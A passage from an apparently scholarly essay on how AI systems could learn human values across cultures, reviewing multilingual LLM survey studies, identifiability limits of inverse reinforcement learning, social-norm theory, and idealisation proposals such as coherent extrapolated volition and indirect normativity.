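| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

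Changing the language moved every model's answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but only Gemini's ended up closer to the answers of people who speak that language, and only slightly. Asking the models to predict the speakers' answers brought all four closer, cutting GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.34 to 0.27. Even perfect predictions would leave some distance, because each model gave only one answer per question and the speakers disagree with one another.

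Free writing shows a similar pattern. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. On each topic, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten that were supposed to be neutral. The researchers measured whether the neutral passages were closer to those in favour or those against. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But the differences between languages changed from topic to topic, and they matched differences in the World Values Survey no better than chance. The models largely shared the same pattern of differences, perhaps because they had trained on much of the same text. They also all received the same translated prompts, which could have produced some of the pattern.

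Changing the language can move two models in opposite directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, with the user naming his home country. Switching from English to that country's language made Claude's advice slightly more family-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The paper's main claim, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, is not reliable because the paper mislabels questions from the World Values Survey. It lists Q75 and Q45 as questions about gender roles and divorce, but the survey's questionnaire shows that they are about confidence in universities and respect for authority.

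Switching languages therefore affects models in about the same way as it affects the students given the footbridge dilemma. It changes the answers, but usually not towards the values of the people who speak the new language.

### When the order of the answers matters

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption with five leading models of the time and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its wording. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the answers might therefore be enough to make a model resemble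 a different country.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o did favour some countries when forced to choose a side, but when given a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The format therefore matters a great deal, but the result does not prove that the model is impartial. It may have learned in training that "no preference" is the proper answer to such a question, and a person who gives that answer may still favour some nationalities in practice.

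*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges that human answers also change with the wording and order of questions. Researchers can deal with this by averaging over many versions of each question, which works for models too. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts differed. When they split the passages in half, the two halves gave quite different results for a single model, language and topic (a correlation of 0.40) but agreed closely on the overall pattern across languages and topics (0.93).

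Asking better questions also helps. Daryani and colleagues asked the models what share of a population would choose each option, instead of asking for one answer. They cite research in which rewording such questions hardly changed the estimates, with correlations above 0.96.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were real respondents from 30 countries. On 11 of the questions, one model ranked the countries roughly backwards. Its worst result was on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation with the real ranking was −0.82. Nearly all of these 11 questions had scales that ran the opposite way from the question, and the prompt gave the scale only as numbers. Stating in words what each end of the scale meant improved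 the ranking and largely removed this kind of instability. The model apparently had the right information about the countries but applied the scale in the wrong direction.

These replies successfully defend results that average over many wordings, but not those that rest on a single prompt. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. Averaging does not solve another problem, however. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that a model can agree with people on average even though its answers are not correlated with each other in the way people's answers are. For example, it might match a country's views on religion and divorce but miss the connection between them.

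### Values, or talk about values?

Wang also tested how well models simulate the values of countries and of the people within them. When the prompt gave only a respondent's sex and age, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it. The models captured very little of the difference between people from the same country. The typical correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was less than 0.03, while a simple statistical model with five demographic facts reached 0.21. Most of the variation in people's values lies within countries, so these models missed most of what a value learner would need to learn.

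The models did relatively well on trust in institutions and badly on several questions about income, health and safety. Wang suggests that models reproduce what is publicly said about a country more than what its residents say about themselves. Journalists and academics write more about whether Danes trust their police than about whether Danes feel safe walking home. This explanation is plausible, but Wang arrived at it after seeing the results, and the direction of the answer scales explains much of the difference between questions. Both models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be better at telling individuals apart.

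The results of Wedgwood and colleagues fit this suggestion. Three of the four models matched the survey most closely when asked to predict what a local would answer, and GPT-5.4 hardly changed its answers when told only that the user was from the country. Knowing what people value without acting on it is not necessarily a fault in a value learner, since a machine can understand what a mourner in Bhubaneswar owes his father without following the rule itself. But its designers still have to make it use that knowledge when it gives advice.

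Surveys cannot show whether a model has learned people's values or only what they say about them, because surveys record only what people say. A model that matched the World Values Survey perfectly could reproduce what people tell interviewers without predicting how they act. Small children in Boston gave away far fewer stickers than they thought they should, and adults also fall short of the values they profess. A better test would be to have a model predict how people in a particular town will split money in a game nobody has played there, and then run the game.

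Text also leaves things out. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they cannot state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A novel may mention that a man stood too close without giving the distance. Still, text contains much more than the rules people state, because it also describes what they do. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models have already learned that a stray sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to somebody than a stray phone, although hardly anyone would write that down as a rule.

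This evidence suggests that a model trained on text learns from a mixture of what many societies write about their own values and other people's. When a prompt names a country, the model describes that country's average values fairly accurately. The description is probably better when the people who live by a value also write about it. For example, Americans have written most of what a model can read about American values, but for the Hadza's values it has to rely largely on what anthropologists have written.

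## What goes wrong when values are inferred from one person at a time?

A machine could watch one Hadza woman for a year and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer her values from what she does, rather than rely on what anthropologists have written about the Hadza. But her behaviour also reflects the expectations of the people around her, and a learner that treats her as an isolated individual will mistake some of their influence for her own values. An invented example shows this more clearly than real data because we can decide the right answer in advance.

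### Two people who share their food

Anna and Peter live in the same village, and each often comes home with food that a neighbour could use. Suppose that for both of them

log-odds of sharing = w − c + k·n

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of sharing divided by the chance of keeping the food. w is how much the person cares about the recipient, c is how much the person loses by giving the food away, n is the share of neighbours who disapprove of keeping it, and k is the weight the person gives to the neighbours' disapproval. c is 2 for both. All the neighbours disapprove if they see someone keep food, so n is 1 in public and 0 when nobody is looking.

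| | w | k | Shares in public | Shares unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Peter | 0 | 3 | 73% | 12% |

In public, the log-odds of sharing are 1 for both Anna and Peter, a 73% chance. When nobody is looking, Anna's stay at 1 and Peter's fall to −2.

A learner that sees only public choices can work out w + k·n if it knows the cost. For both Anna and Peter the sum is 3. With more days of the same kind of data, the learner can estimate the sum more precisely, but it still can't separate w from k·n. A learner without a k in its model will conclude that the two care equally about their neighbours, and will be wrong about Peter.

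Even a learner that allows for both possibilities needs the right data. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to Peter being like Anna and 50% to the correct description of him. After a thousand public meals, those probabilities will be the same. If it then learns that he once kept the food when no one was watching, the probability of the correct description rises to 77%.

The formula is the choice rule from the tipping example, with β set to 1 and the reward split into parts. Economists have long used it to infer preferences from choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL researchers independently arrived at almost the same mathematics. Both fields still face the identification problem.

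Choices that unfold over time add another ambiguity. Peter might share because he dislikes disapproval tonight, or because he hopes his neighbours will feed him next week. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much of a reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 20 numbers, but behaviour reveals only ten, the chance of sharing in each situation. Ten numbers therefore remain free even if the learner knows the behaviour perfectly.

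Cao and his co-authors prove that a learner can recover the reward, apart from a constant that affects no choices, if it observes someone acting on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or with two different rates of discounting the future. For Peter, an evening when nobody is looking is a different environment, because keeping the food no longer leads to disapproval. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to choose the environments needs only a few experiments.

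Nobody can rearrange a village at will, so an alternative is to compare people who already live in different places. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when this works, provided the people have the same reward function. If Peter's cousin in another village keeps her food, that could be because her neighbours don't mind or because she cares less than he does. People differ so much within a single country that the learner has to observe Peter himself in both settings.

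### Wanting the opposite of what you do

All of this assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Anna may like sharing and choose sensibly, hate sharing and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy her, or want nothing and share by reflex. These explanations can match her behaviour in every setting, so here it doesn't help to include the choices she makes in private.

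Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs to a program for Anna's true likes and biases turns it into a program for their opposites, so the two are almost equally simple. The explanation in which she wants nothing is probably simpler than the truth, because it doesn't have to specify which biases she has or how strong they are, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A learner that knows only her behaviour therefore risks serving her very badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

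People do manage to work out what others want, so they must rely on more than observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the starting points that people share "normative assumptions". They also cite evidence that these assumptions vary between cultures, including a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An account of someone's wants and errors therefore also reflects the assumptions of the person who wrote it.

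This affects Peter even after a learner has measured his w and k exactly. Someone still has to decide whether k·n belongs to his reward or to his planner, because his choices are the same either way. If it belongs to his reward, he values his neighbours' good opinion, and a machine that serves him should help him keep it. If it belongs to his planner, he is giving in to pressure and would be better off keeping his food. An elder in his village would probably choose the first description, and a visitor who admires independence might choose the second.

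Despite the theorem, inferring values from behaviour can work in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh time against distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. Assuming that travellers choose sensibly, with some noise, was enough, presumably because few people want to arrive late and few choose a route to win other people's approval.

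For harder cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This assumption counts against the idea that Anna always picks what she hates, since nobody saves effort that way. It helps less with Peter, because following the local rule without thinking saves him effort whether he values the rule or merely puts up with it.

### Preferences with conditions attached

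Peter's preference for sharing is what Bicchieri calls a conditional preference. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, a rule is a social norm if enough people know that it exists and prefer to follow it when they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. The n in the example represents only others' expectations, so a fuller model would add a term for how many neighbours actually share.

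By this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. If everyone in a village would gladly share food as long as the others did, but each expects the others to keep theirs, no one will share. A learner that watched them one at a time would estimate w to be near zero for each. It would then fail to predict that sharing could spread quickly if people came to expect others to share.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to distinguish following a norm from kinder motives. Two strangers each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how four kinds of player would rank the outcomes.

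| Outcome | Self-interested | Altruist | Benevolent | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Only the other cooperates | 1st | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| Only the player cooperates | 4th | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Both defect | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

The self-interested player always defects and the altruist always cooperates, so they are easy to recognise. The benevolent player and the norm follower are hard to tell apart, because both cooperate with someone who is sure to cooperate and defect against someone who is sure to defect. They disagree only about whether it is worse to cheat or to be cheated, and neither can choose between those two outcomes, because switching between them would also require the other player to change their move.

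The benevolent player and the norm follower can still behave differently when they are unsure what the other player will do. Suppose the four places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The benevolent player will then cooperate if she thinks the other player is more than 25% likely to cooperate, while the norm follower needs more than 50%. To tell them apart, a learner therefore has to know what each believes about the other player, and it can't infer that from the choice alone.

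Bicchieri and Alex Chavez varied such beliefs in a 2010 experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A proposer could split $10 equally with a second player, take $8 and leave $2, or toss a coin to choose between those splits. Most players believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin more often when the second player could see that it had been used than in the other versions of the experiment. When the second player could not tell whether the proposer had tossed a coin or deliberately taken $8, taking $8 was the most common choice. The proposers' idea of fairness had not changed between versions, but in this one they could ignore it without anyone knowing.

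### What a single number leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble begins with treating preferences as basic. Preferences are rankings that people construct from reasons. People evaluate the options by standards such as kindness or fairness, weigh these against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Other people can influence this process in two ways, and a single reward value for "shares food" could represent either. A person may follow a norm because it is convenient, as Peter may, or concern for others may be part of what she values, as with a parent who wants her child to do well or a feminist who wants to uphold a norm of equality.

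*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as the result of a social process that never stops. On this view, people respond to a situation by completing a pattern from their memories, their sense of who they are and the people they are with. The paper says a model of revealed preferences cannot handle someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. This is true of a model with one fixed ranking, but a reward function that depended on the person's age or recent listening could handle the change easily. Its designers would have to know which parts of a person's life to include, though, and data from one person over a short time would give them little evidence for that choice.

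De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a related complaint but is much more hopeful. People care about many things they never get a chance to demonstrate. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run from one. A machine could still infer such values, because people value some things for the sake of others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. A utility function leaves out this dependence, since it can record that a woman values both a flu vaccination and not having flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

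His formula for the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about. Applied to the village, leaving out the cost, it gives

value of sharing = value of sharing in itself + (value of good standing − value of bad standing) × (increase in the chance of good standing from sharing)

For Anna, the first term is 3 and the second is zero. For Peter, the first is zero and the second is k·n, where k is how much more he values good standing than bad and n is how much sharing raises his chance of good standing. A learner that kept each person's reason for sharing would expect Peter to do other things for his reputation, such as helping to mend a roof, and would expect Anna to leave food for a neighbour who will never find out who brought it.

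This improves on a bare utility function, but de Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts about one person, and part of this explanation, how much sharing helps Peter's standing, depends on the village. The paper's examples are also the easiest kind, because almost everyone wants to avoid flu and scorpions. The mourning rules in Bhubaneswar would be harder to infer, since they depend on what counts there as honouring a father.

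Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should be aligned with the standards of its role rather than with preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, these are the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that what someone prefers in one context carries over to another, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and lets the person's values change without steering them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much current training already works like this. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard and may not pick the answer they would enjoy most.

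This would help with Peter, since an assistant that doesn't extrapolate from public to private meals would ask him before giving his dinner away. But as they acknowledge, the assistant must still learn the preferences of each person it helps, so the identification problem remains. It also needs standards for its role, which they leave society to agree on.

### Is the culture already inside the person?

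A defender of individual data can reply, as Parsons might have, that if Anna's parents taught her to care about hungry neighbours, her w already includes that concern.

This is right about Anna and half right about Peter. His sensitivity to disapproval is also his own, but n depends on his neighbours. His data include the effect of their opinions while the machine was watching, so if they stop caring or he moves away, the old data will mislead the machine.

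How much this matters depends on how many people are like Peter. In the baseline experiments of *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), between 55% and 70% of anonymous participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them money. The whole series of online experiments had 14,034 English-speaking participants. Many people evidently have internal reasons to follow rules even when nobody is watching. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research from 1960 in which people's beliefs about honesty, which are usually acquired in childhood, often did not match their behavior. So someone may learn a rule early and still not follow it.

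The experiments by Gächter and colleagues also show that the village formula is too simple. Suppose a third villager, Ruth, cares nothing for the recipient or for disapproval but respects the rule that people should share. If this respect has a weight of 3, she shares 73% of the time both in public and unobserved, just as Anna does. To tell them apart, the learner would have to see them somewhere without such a rule, where Anna would still share at the same rate while Ruth's rate would fall to 12%. The difference could matter a great deal when a machine advises someone who is about to emigrate.

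Migration can supply this kind of data if someone records how the same people behave before and after they move, but the data would take years to interpret. Bicchieri suggests that people keep following a norm that served them well, even in new places, until its disadvantages are clearly too great, so Peter might go on sharing for months among strangers who don't expect it. His values could also change in the meantime. If he stops sharing soon after he moves and starts again whenever he visits home, he was probably responding to other people's expectations. A slow change that persists on visits home looks more like a change in his values. Migrants also choose to leave, and their incomes usually change when they do, so the comparison will never be as well controlled as an experiment.

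### Putting the neighbours into the model

The designers of a learner can also measure n and include it in the description of the situation. The learner then compares Peter's choices at different levels of disapproval and works out w and k separately. In such models, one person's utility depends partly on what others want or on the norms around her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard these models as a partial solution.

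It works well for prediction if n varies enough. With 100 public and 100 unobserved meals, the learner would estimate Peter's k at about 3, with a standard error of 0.4. If the share of neighbours who disapproved ranged only from 90% to 100%, the same number of meals would give a standard error of about 3.1, which is too large to rule out a k of zero. A strong norm leaves little variation to learn from, so the learner will know least about how much behaviour depends on a norm when almost everybody supports it.

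Peter responds to what he believes n to be, and he may be wrong. In the early 1970s, all the landlords in an Oregon study said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri describes how a group can keep a norm that most members privately dislike, because each takes the others' obedience as a sign that they believe in it. A learner that counted private opinions would estimate n too low to explain what these people do.

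Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber measured what people believe about a norm by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate various actions were. They paid participants for giving the most common rating instead of their own opinion. The ratings helped predict how other people split money. This method works for a game with a few possible moves, but covering ordinary life would take a great many ratings.

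People can also avoid the situations in which a norm applies. According to Turnbull, the Ik hunted alone, and they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. A record of how they responded to offers of help would contain few cases, because the norm of returning favours led them to avoid such offers.

A model of Peter alone treats his neighbours' disapproval as fixed, but it may depend on what he and others do. Suppose everyone in a village is exactly like Peter, and only those who share their food disapprove of those who keep it. If everyone disapproves at first, 73% share. Then only 73% disapprove, so 55% share, then 41%, then 32%, until sharing settles at about 20%. In a village of people like Anna, sharing stays at 73%. A learner with an accurate model of every inhabitant could still miss this difference if it held the level of disapproval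 fixed. Some researchers now start from the group and have a learner infer the norm from what people do and what they punish, as in *NormGym* (2026).

### A separate model for everyone

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a machine should have no values of its own. It should try to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn them from behaviour. It should keep a separate model for each person, so that it can learn what a cruel man wants without becoming cruel.

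This way, the machine doesn't have to apply one culture's values to everyone or treat people as copies of their national average. A machine that gave equal weight to both theories about Peter would put the chance that he wants to share an unobserved meal at about 42%, so it would have good reason to ask him. But it has to consider the right theories. If its model leaves out k, it will be confident that he cares about his neighbours, and will share his meals with them even when nobody is watching.

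Fitting a separate model to each person does not separate w from k in any of the models. It may make separating them harder, because the learner can't pool data across people and has to find enough variety in each person's life. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) built a version of this approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns what each value means in a given setting, such as what makes one route safer than another, and then how much weight each agent gives to each value. They tested it on simulated firefighters and simulated journeys through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They assumed that the agents act mainly on their values, so the tests can't show whether the method would mistake fear of disapproval for a value.

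Even with a perfect model of Peter, it would be unclear what satisfying his preferences means. The easiest way to satisfy them might be to hide his food from the neighbours. Russell's machine would also count the hungry neighbour's preferences, which might stop it from hiding the food. But Peter himself could want to escape the sharing norm tonight and still want the village to keep it, for instance because he may be the hungry one next year. His choices about dinner don't reveal that he wants the norm kept. The learner would have to ask him, or see how he voted if the village ever met to decide whether to keep it.

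The machine also needs to learn what Peter chooses in private without changing those choices by watching him. If he thinks his neighbours might see the recordings from a camera in his kitchen, he may choose his meals as if they were in the room. Experimenters deal with this problem by making choices anonymous, but a machine that is supposed to serve Peter in particular has to know which choices were his.

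## Would idealising a person remove the influence of society?

Peter shares his food partly because his neighbours would disapprove if he kept it, and a machine that learned only from his choices could mistake their wishes for his. Its designers might hope to avoid this by idealising Peter, which means asking what he would want if he knew more, had time to think and had sorted out his contradictory wishes. They could reasonably expect someone who had thought everything through to no longer do things just because other people do them.

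Idealising a person removes some of society's influence, mainly the influence that works through false beliefs. The rest either stays in the idealised person or comes back through the process of idealising her.

### A fully informed adviser

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed and clear-headed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account those are good for him.

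Richard Brandt went further by excluding other people's influence from the process. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind while nobody uses prestige, praise, reward or punishment to influence her. Brandt expected this to remove some desires that come from a person's culture. For example, a woman might dislike the idea of a certain job only because her parents looked down on it, and lose the dislike once she thought hard about what the job involves. But any desire that survives counts as rational, even a prejudice too deeply ingrained in childhood for the process to remove.

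Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires. He thought that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he was right, a machine could ignore upbringing, because people raised differently would have the same desires once idealised.

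To say which life would be best for someone, the informed adviser has to compare all the lives open to that person. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach "unworkable". The adviser has to know what each life is like from the inside, so descriptions are not enough. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. For example, not knowing the alternatives is part of what it is like to be an Amish person who has known nothing else, and an adviser who remembers ten years in Manhattan cannot have that experience. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and got all her memories back at the end, she would have to weigh memories that belong to very different points of view, and it is unclear which point of view she should weigh them from.

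Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. How a person responds to a fact depends on her character. A devout woman and a sceptical one could both learn everything about life in a convent and be moved by different parts of it. An adviser who could understand every life as the person living it does would need a character very unlike that of the woman she advises, so it is doubtful that the woman should take her advice. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the requirement behind this worry, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be "completely alien to the agent's own ends and goals".

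We can't choose between two methods of comparing lives here in the usual way, by checking which one gets the right answer more often. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, points out that people who hold these theories typically think the idealised response makes a thing good, so there is no separate fact for the response to get right.

These objections are stronger against a complete ranking of lives than against more modest uses of idealisation. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but doesn't need to know what life in a convent is like. Idealisation can be useful without ranking every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" is useful even if it doesn't settle every case. But the comparison of lives fails when they belong to different communities, which is where a machine would most need it if it were trying to separate what a person wants from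 what her surroundings have taught her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

The best-known version for AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was thinking of a machine much more powerful than people, and he wanted it first to work out what humanity would wish for under better conditions, and then to act on the wishes that people shared. His definition has eight clauses, which he explains mostly through the example of a man called Fred.

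| Clause | What it adds | Yudkowsky's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Facts | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
| "Thought faster" | Time and intelligence | After another week's thought, someone would find a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Wishes about one's own character | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and would be horrified by this if he hated less |
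| "Had grown up farther together" | Other people | People predictably interact, and this changes them |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | A limit on guessing | Where humanity's course is still open, the machine should wait for people to decide |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | A way to combine wishes | A strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60% |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A say in what counts | Fred may not want his hatred to count |
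| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | A way out | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky also defines three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would want the banana only if she didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. The distance is short in Fred's case, because he would agree at once that he wants box B. At a medium distance, the explanation would take long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

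The machine should do less as spread, muddle and distance increase, especially when it would be steering people towards something rather than preventing harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to eat them. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

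The fourth clause brings in society. Yudkowsky says the machine should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". His first reason is that people do interact, so leaving this out would make the prediction less accurate. He also thinks social forces help to make people nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to include them.

Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows why he could hardly do otherwise. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. He says that plan exists only in the child's genes and its parents' minds. A machine that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a strange and powerful mind that had never become recognisably human. The evidence on how children acquire values broadly supports him, since they get most of their norms from other people. If Heyes is right that they even learn from others how to think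 about rules, extrapolating a baby alone would leave out much of what makes an adult able to have values.

The proposal therefore keeps the influence of society, but replaces the society a person actually grew up in with an imagined one in which everyone has grown up further. Yudkowsky wants to filter out some influences, which might include the most appealing trash television. But the people who decide what to filter out are themselves products of the influences that remain. Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start with people as they are and improve them in steps, because no one can use a wiser self's definition of wisdom before becoming wiser.

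*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), shows how easy it is to overlook this. They recommend extrapolation partly because it could update "the accidental products of culture and evolution". For example, a Christian and a Muslim who learned that neither of their gods exists might come to want more similar things. Muehlhauser and Helm also say that the clause about growing up together "seems especially vulnerable", but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that growing up together for longer would create new accidents of culture while removing the old ones.

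### Predicting a society

The machine also has to predict how all these people would affect one another. Yudkowsky concedes that this is probably impossible in detail, but says the same is true of predicting a single person. He suggests that predicting a whole population may be easier. A machine might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposition, without being able to predict what any one of them would think.

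This would be reasonable if people made up their minds separately. If 10,000 people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would fall within about one percentage point of 80% in 99 cases out of 100. The share is much harder to predict when people influence one another, because chance differences in early opinions can spread instead of cancelling out.

Michael Macy and colleagues demonstrated this in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019). They divided American Democrats and Republicans at random into separate online groups and asked them about unfamiliar political issues. In some groups, participants could see which party had so far shown more support. The same issue could become a Democratic cause in one group and a Republican cause in another, depending on what the first few people had said. A good forecast for one group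 would have been badly wrong for another group of similar people. The participants had little reason to care about these issues, so the result is weaker evidence about matters such as murder. Yudkowsky expects his method to work best for obvious necessities, and this experiment gives no reason to doubt that.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that the proposal fails because people's values depend on their society. A forager who wants to become chief might have become a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances, so the paper concludes that there is no set of values he "really" wants. One commenter replies that there can still be a fact of the matter, but that the answer has to cover many different cases. That is correct, since a complete list of what the forager would want in each set of circumstances would be a fact about him. But the machine would still need a way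 to choose which entry on the list to act on.

Yudkowsky always presented his proposal as unfinished. He wrote in 2004 that he might scrap it the following year, and he later favoured giving the first very capable AI systems limited tasks and postponing extrapolation.

### One person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to avoid predicting humanity by starting with one person. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano wanted a definition precise enough to write as a program.

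The definition combines a mathematical model of a particular person, which researchers would derive from measurements of her brain, with a simulated environment in which she has a computer with unlimited power. She thinks for as long as she likes, builds whatever tools she needs and produces an evaluation, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI can reason about what she would probably decide without running the simulation, much as we can be fairly sure that she would not approve of torture. Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

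As described, this is close to Yudkowsky's padded cell. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter imagined kidnapping Christiano and making him spend the rest of his life in a box working on one moral question. The commenter suggested that Christiano might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with an unlimited computer would first make her surroundings very pleasant, and then create a community to work with from copies of herself, copies of other people or people from simulated worlds like Earth.

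This answers the worry about loneliness well, but it means that Christiano's person has to rebuild a society almost at once. She would choose its members and rules using the values her upbringing gave her, and the community would then shape what she thought next. Other commenters warned that an early decision about the surroundings could affect every later one, and that someone who can have any company she likes may never get round to the question. Another doubted that one person could found a society while keeping her own values steady. A community of copies would be an especially odd place to think, since everybody in it would have the same childhood and blind spots.

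Christiano pointed out that the situation could change the simulated person's values. Once she realised that she existed only in a hypothetical, she might care more about hypothetical people. Small details could matter too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether she should feel hunger, or be able to go for a walk if that is how she thinks best, and concludes that the proposal is "far from value-neutral". *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal hands the hard work to simulated people and so doesn't explain how extrapolating values would work. That is true, but Christiano did this deliberately because he thought philosophical work could wait until people had more time.

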